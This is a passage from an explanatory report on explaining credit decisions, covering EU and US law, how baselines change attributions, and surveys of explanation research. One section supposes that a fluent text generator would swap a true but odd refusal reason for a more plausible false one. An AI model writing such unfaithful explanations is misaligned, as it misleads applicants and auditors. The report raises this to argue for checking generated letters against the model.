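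Under the ruling, a company can't send only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It has to explain the calculation even when the calculation is complex. The ruling doesn't prevent it from sending a formula along with the explanation.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. In the loan example, the lender could write that about $18,300 more income, with the same debt, would have brought the applicant to the approval threshold.

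A company has to compute a counterfactual with the model that made the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had used the score it sent to CK, it might have told her that she needed no change. A counterfactual also describes only the model's behavior, so the lender that reads income from tax returns and the one that reads it from bank statements could both truthfully send the letter about $18,300. Someone who takes "procedure" literally might therefore want more than a counterfactual. The judgment requires that people understand which of their data the company used, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used them.

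The judges did not adopt the expert's list. A separate part of the GDPR lets CK check that her personal data are correct, but that check would not show whether the explanation matches the calculation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

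This arrangement could make good use of both kinds of explanation, with an official examining the formula and CK receiving a plain account of it. However, the official receives the formula to decide what CK may see, and the judgment sets out no procedure for checking the plain account against the formula. If a person received a poor score and a false explanation, a court would not have the clue that alerted the Vienna court in CK's case.

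### Specific reasons under American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, requires these reasons to be specific, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. Under the quoted text, citing the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*.

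Under the commentary, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender that refuses credit based on a scoring system may name only factors in that system and may not leave out a principal one. The invented loan letter breaks these rules by citing length of employment, and it may also break them by omitting debt.

The requirement applies to human decisions as well. If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed in the applicant's record. If a model and an officer both take part, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose the loan model approves someone with log-odds of 0.1, and an officer then refuses the loan because the person has been in their job for only three weeks. The correct reason is "length of employment", and citing income would be wrong even though income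 lowered the model's score.

The commentary demands less than the European ruling in one respect, since lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Lenders do not have to give a particular number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A notice to the refused loan applicant could therefore list only "income" and "debt", which would be accurate but would not let the applicant work out what would have led to approval.

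### How the leading reason can change

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select the principal reasons from a score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and names the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can come from all applicants, or only from those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark.

In the loan model, income is worth 1.2·z1 points and debt −0.8·z2, so the refused applicant gets −1.2 points for income and −0.4 for debt. The average applicant gets 0 points for both. Suppose that applicants who barely pass have, on average, z1 = −0.9 and z2 = −0.725. They have low incomes but make up for them with low debts. They get −1.08 points for income and 0.58 for debt, and adding the constant of 0.5 brings their total to 0, which is the threshold.

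| Applicants used for comparison | Shortfall in income points | Shortfall in debt points | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.2 | 0.4 | Income |
| Applicants who barely passed | 0.12 | 0.98 | Debt |

Changing the baseline changes the leading reason from income to debt, although the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same. Every attribution depends on its baseline. Both calculations are correct, and the regulator accepts either baseline.

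An applicant may well read the first reason in the letter as advice. If the letter lists debt first, the applicant might reduce it to the level of people who barely passed. The log-odds would then be 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.58 = −0.12, and the lender would refuse again. The two shortfalls in the bottom row of the table add up to the 1.1 points the applicant lacks, so removing only one is not enough. If the letter lists income first and the applicant reaches the average income, the log-odds become 0.1 and the lender approves. The applicant could not learn from either ranking which change would lead to approval, but could learn it from a counterfactual.

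When a model uses only two factors, the lender can name both, and their order may not matter much. But if the model uses twenty and the letter lists four, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors the letter leaves out. A lender could rank the factors against two different groups and send whichever ranking is less embarrassing. The simplest protection would be for the lender to choose one comparison group in advance, use it for every applicant, and name it in the letter.

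### Models without separate points

Both of the CFPB's methods assume that each factor has its own score. That is true of the loan model, but not of a neural network in which the effect of income depends on debt. For such a network, the lender first has to compute each factor's contribution. The commentary settles one of the choices this involves. It rules out taking reasons from conditional Shapley values, because the lender could then cite length of employment, a factor that its system had not scored.

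A list of factors also cannot show how they combine. An applicant with neither a guarantor nor collateral would receive the same two reasons under the AND and OR lending rules, even though a guarantor or collateral alone would be enough only under the OR rule.

The regulator, the CFPB, once offered guidance specifically on complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed whether lenders using artificial intelligence may rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the real ones.

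According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports the withdrawal of multiple guidance documents on refusal notices for decisions made by artificial intelligence or complex credit models.

The regulation remains in force even though the guidance interpreting it has been withdrawn. Its commentary requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored, so a lender would still break the rule by ticking "length of employment" on a checklist because it is the closest option to the factor actually scored. Lenders and applicants have lost the regulator's advice on how to apply this requirement to models that do not give each factor its own points.

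### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, but that right may have little effect on credit decisions for some time. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, a person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The organization that uses the system, such as a lender, must provide the explanation, and the system's developer must supply the information the lender needs.

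*New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry association Leaseurope, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Because the right concerns the system's role in a decision, it appears to extend to cases where a loan officer decides with a model's help. The GDPR right in CK's case, by contrast, covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

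It is unclear when Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. The act's general date of application is August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, neither changes Article 86 nor gives it a separate date, so the article appears to apply already. But the amendments postpone other rules for high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, until December 2, 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. Until they apply, a lender can argue that none of its models is legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover them.

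For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the amended act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. On a plain reading, a private lender that introduced a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changed it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The lender would still have to meet the GDPR's requirements for fully automated decisions.

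### Putting the reasons into words

Fluent text has a real use here because the GDPR requires clear and plain language. A contribution of −1.2 on a log-odds scale is not plain language. A text generator could convert standard deviations into dollars, name the comparison group, adapt the wording to the reader and translate the letter. The refused applicant might receive this:

"We refused your application because of your income and your debt. When we compared your application with those we narrowly approved, your debt made the larger difference. With the same debt, an income about $18,300 higher would have brought you to our approval threshold."

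A program can check each of these statements before the lender sends the letter. Income and debt must be among the factors the model scored, the ranking must match the shortfalls of 0.12 and 0.98, and a query to the model must confirm the $18,300 figure. If the generator added a sentence about length of employment, the first check would catch it. The applicant cannot run these checks, so an auditor or regulator needs access to the model and a record of the version used for the decision.

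The generator cannot replace the calculation that selects the reasons. Without that calculation, a more fluent generator may do more harm, because real reasons can look odd. For example, the CFPB says a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A generator trained to write convincing letters would tend to replace it with a more plausible reason, such as income. The applicant would then not know that the car's age had counted, and so would have no reason to question its use.

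## What surveys of the literature show about the separation

A lender needs methods from research on both attribution and text generation to write a refusal letter that is accurate and readable. If researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work, that could help explain why many generators make no use of the classifier and why many attributions are hard for applicants to use. Surveys of thousands of papers on explanation give a good idea of how common each kind of explanation is, but provide much less information about which researchers read each other's work.

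### How common each kind of explanation is

Calderon and Reichart searched a database of scientific papers for work on interpreting language-processing models and found 14,676 candidates. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select the relevant papers based on titles and abstracts, which left 2,009. They also used it to assign each paper to one type of method. One of the researchers then labeled 100 papers by hand, and the type of method matched Gemini's label for 92% of them. About three quarters of the 2,009 papers came from language processing or computer science, and the rest from fields such as medicine and psychology.

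These are the percentages for papers from 2023 and 2024, divided by whether the abstract mentioned a large language model:

| Type of explanation | Language processing, without | Language processing, with | Other fields, without | Other fields, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution other than LIME and SHAP | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Natural-language explanation | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |

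The difference between 17.5% and 4.3% shows that researchers who worked with large language models seldom used LIME or SHAP. It is not a decline over time, because all four columns cover the same two years. Judging by the percentages, the two columns for other fields seem to cover 160 and 115 papers, which would mean 28 papers against 5 for LIME and SHAP, and 10 against 56 for natural-language explanations. Calderon and Reichart also report that within language processing, the share of feature attribution fell from about 45% to about 30% between 2017 and 2024, while the share of natural-language explanations rose from about 10% to about 25%.

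Convenience probably accounts for much of the separation. Calderon and Reichart think that people outside language processing chose LIME and SHAP because the software is easy to use and well documented. Getting an explanation from a large language model is even easier, since the user only has to ask. They call the rapid adoption of such explanations concerning because researchers still dispute their reliability. They also give a technical reason. Many older methods explain a single decision, whereas a language model makes a long series of decisions when it writes a paragraph.

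Gemini could assign only one type to each paper. A paper that turned SHAP values into a written narrative would count as one type or the other, so the survey cannot show how often researchers combine the two.

In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) sorted the explanations in 218 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2020 into 12 forms. If a paper used several forms, they split its weight equally among them. Feature attribution received 43.99% of the weight and free text 7.09%. They did not report how many papers use both forms, but readers could count them from the labels published for every paper.

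They also matched the forms with 43 questions that users ask about AI systems. Five forms address "Why is this instance given this prediction?", including feature attribution and free text. Researchers in the two areas were therefore trying to answer the same question. Neither area did much to explain why a model chose one class over another, since only three of the 218 papers focused on counterfactual explanations.

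The two surveys define natural-language explanation differently, so the difference between 7.09% and 30.8% does not measure growth. Calderon and Reichart include chains of thought and extracts from the input, so their definition puts the extractor that Lei and colleagues built for beer reviews in the same category as generated text. *CAVE* (2024), a paper about explaining whether two documents have the same author, groups that extractor with SHAP and integrated gradients as "extractive rationales" and treats free text separately. Any measure of how far apart the two literatures are depends on which one extractors are assigned to.

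### What the collections leave out

A survey can also miss one literature because of its search terms. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022, 3,101 of them by searching titles and abstracts for at least two terms from a list. The list includes "saliency", "feature attribution" and "feature importance", but not "rationale" or "natural language explanation". The search would find a paper about generated rationales only if the paper also used general terms such as "interpretability" and "explainability".

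Jacovi added the other papers from citations and from reading lists, including one on language processing. The collection therefore includes some work on text explanations, but probably underrepresents it. He warns that he probably missed papers that use different terminology.

The search terms also affect which papers appear influential. Of the ten computer-science papers that the collection's computer-science papers cite most, LIME ranks first, SHAP second, and integrated gradients fifth. None of the ten is about generating text. But searching for "saliency" and "feature attribution" favors papers that cite LIME and SHAP, so the ranking would look much the same whether or not researchers who study text explanations formed a separate group.

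Jacovi writes that explainable AI has communities in many fields, such as medicine, psychology and law, that "do not often interact or share venues". He mentions this as an obstacle to collecting papers, not as a measured result, but his measurements show collaboration and citation between fields increasing. His citation counts cannot show how research on attribution and research on text explanations are related, because most work on both belongs to computer science, which he counts as one field.

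A newer survey has a similar gap. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) covers 3,488 journal articles that have "explainable AI" or a similar term in the title, and groups them by the works they cite. The four largest of the 22 groups draw, respectively, on conceptual papers and surveys, heatmap methods for images, tree-based models, and LIME and related methods. No group's label refers to rationales or generated text.

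This is weak evidence that such work stands apart. The search excluded conference papers, and language-processing researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The groups are also unstable. When Aria and colleagues merged different spellings of the same reference, the new groups had little in common with the old ones (the agreement score was 0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical groups).

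They also found that two articles citing the same works were hardly more likely than a random pair to share keywords (a correlation of 0.04). In this field, then, one can infer very little about what a paper cites from its subject. Most surveys count topics or methods, which cannot show whether two groups of researchers read each other's work.

### Who cites whom

For *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) built a citation network from 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cite them, and identified nine research communities, according to a summary by Gilpin and colleagues. Early artificial intelligence was one community, and interpretable machine learning and "classifier explainers" together formed another. No community was defined by text explanations of classifiers, but there was little such work in 2018.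 The e-SNLI dataset, for example, appeared that year. The result suggests that researchers who explained classifiers were working at some distance from the older research on explanation in AI. It doesn't show how often the two communities still cited each other, because a method that sorts papers into communities will separate them even when there are many citations between them.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*. They started with Jacovi's collection and added papers that cite, or receive citations from, more than one paper in it. This gave them 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. An algorithm sorted the papers into research areas by their citation patterns, and for each pair of areas A and B they computed

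citation rate = citations between A and B / (papers in A × papers in B)

If area A has 50 papers and area B has 40, there are 2,000 possible citations between them, so 10 actual citations give a rate of 0.5%. The rate might be low only because the areas have little to do with each other. Cunningham and Greene therefore predicted each rate from how similar the papers' texts are and how similarly the two areas are connected to the rest of the network. If they predicted 2% for A and B, they would report a knowledge gap.

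Counterfactual explanation and contrastive explanation were two of the four areas with the most consistent gaps. Each had one of its five largest gaps with an area whose typical words include "conversational", "dialog" and "chatbot". So researchers working on at least one type of statistical account had less contact with language research than one would expect from the subject matter.

But most papers about chatbots are not about explaining classifiers. The counterfactual area had even larger gaps with medical imaging and object recognition, so the isolation does not seem to be specific to language. Cunningham and Greene interpret these as gaps between methods and their possible applications. Their network also inherits the bias in Jacovi's search terms, although they should have reduced it by following citations.

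None of these studies directly measures citations between research on statistical accounts and research on natural-language explanations. A study could do so by listing papers from each area, for instance using Shen and Huang's labels, and comparing the citation rate between the two lists with a predicted rate. Until then, the claim that researchers in the two areas ignore each other's work is unproven.

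A citation count would also need careful interpretation. *CAVE* cites the original papers on SHAP and integrated gradients, says that extractive rationales have limited applicability, and uses free text instead. These citations would count as a link between the literatures, but they only explain why *CAVE* makes no further use of attribution.

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched the proceedings of several conferences from 2007 to 2016 for "explain" and "explanation" and collected the words that often occurred nearby. At ACL, the main language-processing conference, these included "features", "examples" and "words". At NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, they included "methods", "algorithms" and "results". The difference is slight, and Doran and colleagues report a large overlap between the two conferences, which they attribute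 to an overlap between the communities. The search would also count unrelated uses of "explain", such as "we explain our notation below".

Their definitions are more useful than their word counts. They call a system interpretable if a user can study how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs, for example by where an input lies relative to a decision boundary. They call a system comprehensible if it produces symbols, usually words, that help a user relate the input to the output, even if its workings are hidden. These definitions nearly match the distinction between a statistical account and a natural-language explanation, so at least some researchers saw in 2017 that people were using one word for both.

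### Explanations read from rules

The distinction mattered less when programs made decisions from written rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which recommended treatments for bacterial infections. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information, and it would print an English version of the rule it was applying.

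A lending system of this type might contain the rule "if income is below $30,000 and debt is above $10,000, refuse". After refusing an applicant, it could print, "I refused because the income is below $30,000 and the debt is above $10,000." This explanation is both computed and written in ordinary language. It is easy to read, and it is faithful because it comes from the rule that made the decision.

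Such a system could not explain why the rule was sensible, because its developers had not included the justification. The developers of a later system, XPLAIN, tried to supply it. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, XPLAIN's successor, EES, was meant to overcome the earlier systems' shortcomings by more directly representing the knowledge that had gone into the decision system. In the lending example, the program might also store the fact that people with large debts have less money left for repayments, and display it when an applicant asks why debt matters.

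Some researchers later separated the explanation from the reasoning on purpose. Wick and Thompson (1992) argued that a trace of every reasoning step suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. They treated explanation as a separate problem, in which a program may reorganize the reasoning and add knowledge that the decision did not require. Ehsan and colleagues went further, giving a program that plays *Frogger* a human player's reasons.

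Machine learning then produced systems without explicit rules. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes language-processing systems as mostly based on "inherently explainable" techniques until deep learning introduced black boxes. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) argues that deep networks in general offer no prospect of intelligible reasoning traces because they are not symbolic. With no rules to print, developers could compute an account from the model's numbers or train a generator to write a plausible one.

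These sources document the loss of readable rules. One can reasonably infer that this loss split the research into two literatures, but the loss cannot be the whole explanation, because Wick and Thompson were already separating text from reasoning when the rules were still readable.

### Data, scoring, venues and audience

Later work on the two kinds of explanation differed in several other ways. The sources document most of these differences, but no study has tested whether any of them kept researchers on the two kinds working separately.

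LIME needs a classifier and some inputs, while a text generator usually needs examples of explanations as well. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes training on human-annotated explanations as the basic approach. Crowd workers can write reasons why one sentence contradicts another, but few lenders have thousands of good written reasons to go with their tables of incomes and debts. This would favor attribution methods such as LIME for tables and generated text for language tasks.

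The separation does not neatly follow the type of input. Many of the articles in Aria and colleagues' collection concern tables and images, with subjects from brain scans to financial fraud. But feature attribution was also the most common type within language processing, both in Shen and Huang's survey and in Calderon and Reichart's. Hendricks and colleagues trained one of the early text generators on photographs of birds. The need for human-written examples is therefore a more plausible cause of the separation than the type of input.

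The two groups also score their results differently. Attribution researchers usually check agreement with the model, for example by deleting the top-ranked features. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter (2019) says that text-generation researchers most often ask people to rate texts, while some use automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with one written by a person.

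The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose a loan officer once wrote, "We refused because your income is low and you are new in your job." A generator that reproduces this sentence gets a perfect BLEU score, although the classifier does not use length of employment. A generator that writes, "We refused because your income is low and your debt is high," gets a lower score, although its statement is true. A test that queried the classifier would rank the second generator higher. Researchers who used only one of these scores could report steady progress that researchers who used the other would not recognize. This difference in scoring is documented. It seems the most likely of the four differences to have kept the literatures apart, but that is an inference.

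The evidence that the two literatures appear in separate venues is weaker. Calderon and Reichart describe LIME and SHAP as methods that originated outside the language-processing community. A 2020 survey of explainable AI for language processing was, to its authors' knowledge, the first of its kind, which suggests that the two fields came into contact late. But Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI at NeurIPS, where Lundberg and Lee had presented SHAP a year earlier. Jacovi's remark about communities that seldom share venues concerns whole disciplines, so it isn't evidence about where these two kinds of work are published.

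Differences in audience are better documented. Reiter notes that Ribeiro and colleagues largely present LIME as a tool that helps developers choose between models and improve them. Researchers in text generation rarely aim to help with debugging and usually write for people who have a decision to make. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* traces the same division back to the 1970s and 1980s, when developers wanted to verify how a system worked and users wanted to know they could trust its output.

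Doran and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who gives patients the main indications behind a diagnosis and colleagues a technical argument from symptoms and test results. The comparison suggests that both kinds of explanation could come from one source. It doesn't mention the safeguard that colleagues can check the doctor's technical argument. A system that generates loan letters may have no such argument to check.

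Non-developers also use attribution methods. Among the papers from 2023 and 2024 that did not involve large language models, LIME and SHAP were almost three times as common outside language processing (17.5%) as within it (6.3%), and Calderon and Reichart consider most people in those other fields to be non-developers. Doctors and social scientists adopted the two methods, even though the methods may have been written for engineers. Ease of use seems to have mattered more than the intended audience, and the same is probably true of prompting a language model for an explanation.

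### Work that connects the two

The historical break between statistical and natural-language explanation was never complete, and some researchers have worked on both for decades. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* notes that natural language has been part of explainable AI since its early days, citing work by Kathleen McKeown and William Swartout, the developer of XPLAIN, among others. McKeown later worked with Biran on the generator that helped people judge a classifier's predictions. Regina Barzilay, whom the survey also cites, published on language for intelligent systems in 1998 and, with Lei and Jaakkola, on extracted rationales in 2016. In 2002, Lacave and Díez reviewed ways to explain Bayesian networks, a type of statistical model.

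Reiter proposed a more deliberate connection, listing four problems in explainable AI that text-generation researchers could solve: evaluating explanations cheaply but reliably, using vague words safely, turning a model's numbers into a narrative, and telling users about poor data.

Vague words are easier to understand than numbers, but readers may misinterpret them. If a lender writes that a "somewhat higher" income would have been enough, the refused applicant might think of an extra $2,000 when the loan model requires about $18,300. Accurate wording also does not help a reader who thinks in other terms. Reiter also describes an ecologist who struggled with a program's explanations of how it classified leaves because they referred to features he did not normally use.

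Reiter's example of a narrative concerns John, a 67-year-old who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and has no family history of lung cancer. A statistical model gives him a 6% chance of developing the disease within six years. Reiter considers a list of the inputs and the result the most accurate explanation. He thinks people would better understand an explanation that John may develop lung cancer because he has smoked for so long, even though he has no family history of it. He concedes that this describes the model less accurately, because the model does not take into account whether each fact is good or bad.

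Attribution research could recover some of that accuracy by measuring how each fact raises or lowers the predicted risk relative to a baseline. If the baseline is the whole population, including people whose relatives had lung cancer, John's lack of a family history should lower his risk, and "even though" is justified. If the baseline is only people with no family history of the disease, his lack of one contributes nothing, and the phrase is misleading. A generator given the attributions and the baseline could choose the right conjunction.

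An attribution would not reveal poor data. Reiter imagines a lung-cancer model trained only on Americans and applied to a resident of Delhi who has been malnourished for most of her life. SHAP values could show exactly how the model arrived at her risk without any sign that the model is unsuited to her. A written explanation can include a warning if someone gives the generator information about the training data.

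*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, has a section on language generation built around Reiter's four problems. More recent work also links language generation with explainable AI. Cedro and Martens studied narratives written from SHAP values, and in natural language autoencoders, a text generator learns directly from a model's activations.

Scoring methods remain the hardest part to share between statistical accounts and generated explanations. Reiter asks whether readers' ratings can reliably estimate trust and similar qualities, and whether researchers need to check the explanations for accuracy first. The invented loan letter would need that check, because readers might rate it highly despite its false reason.
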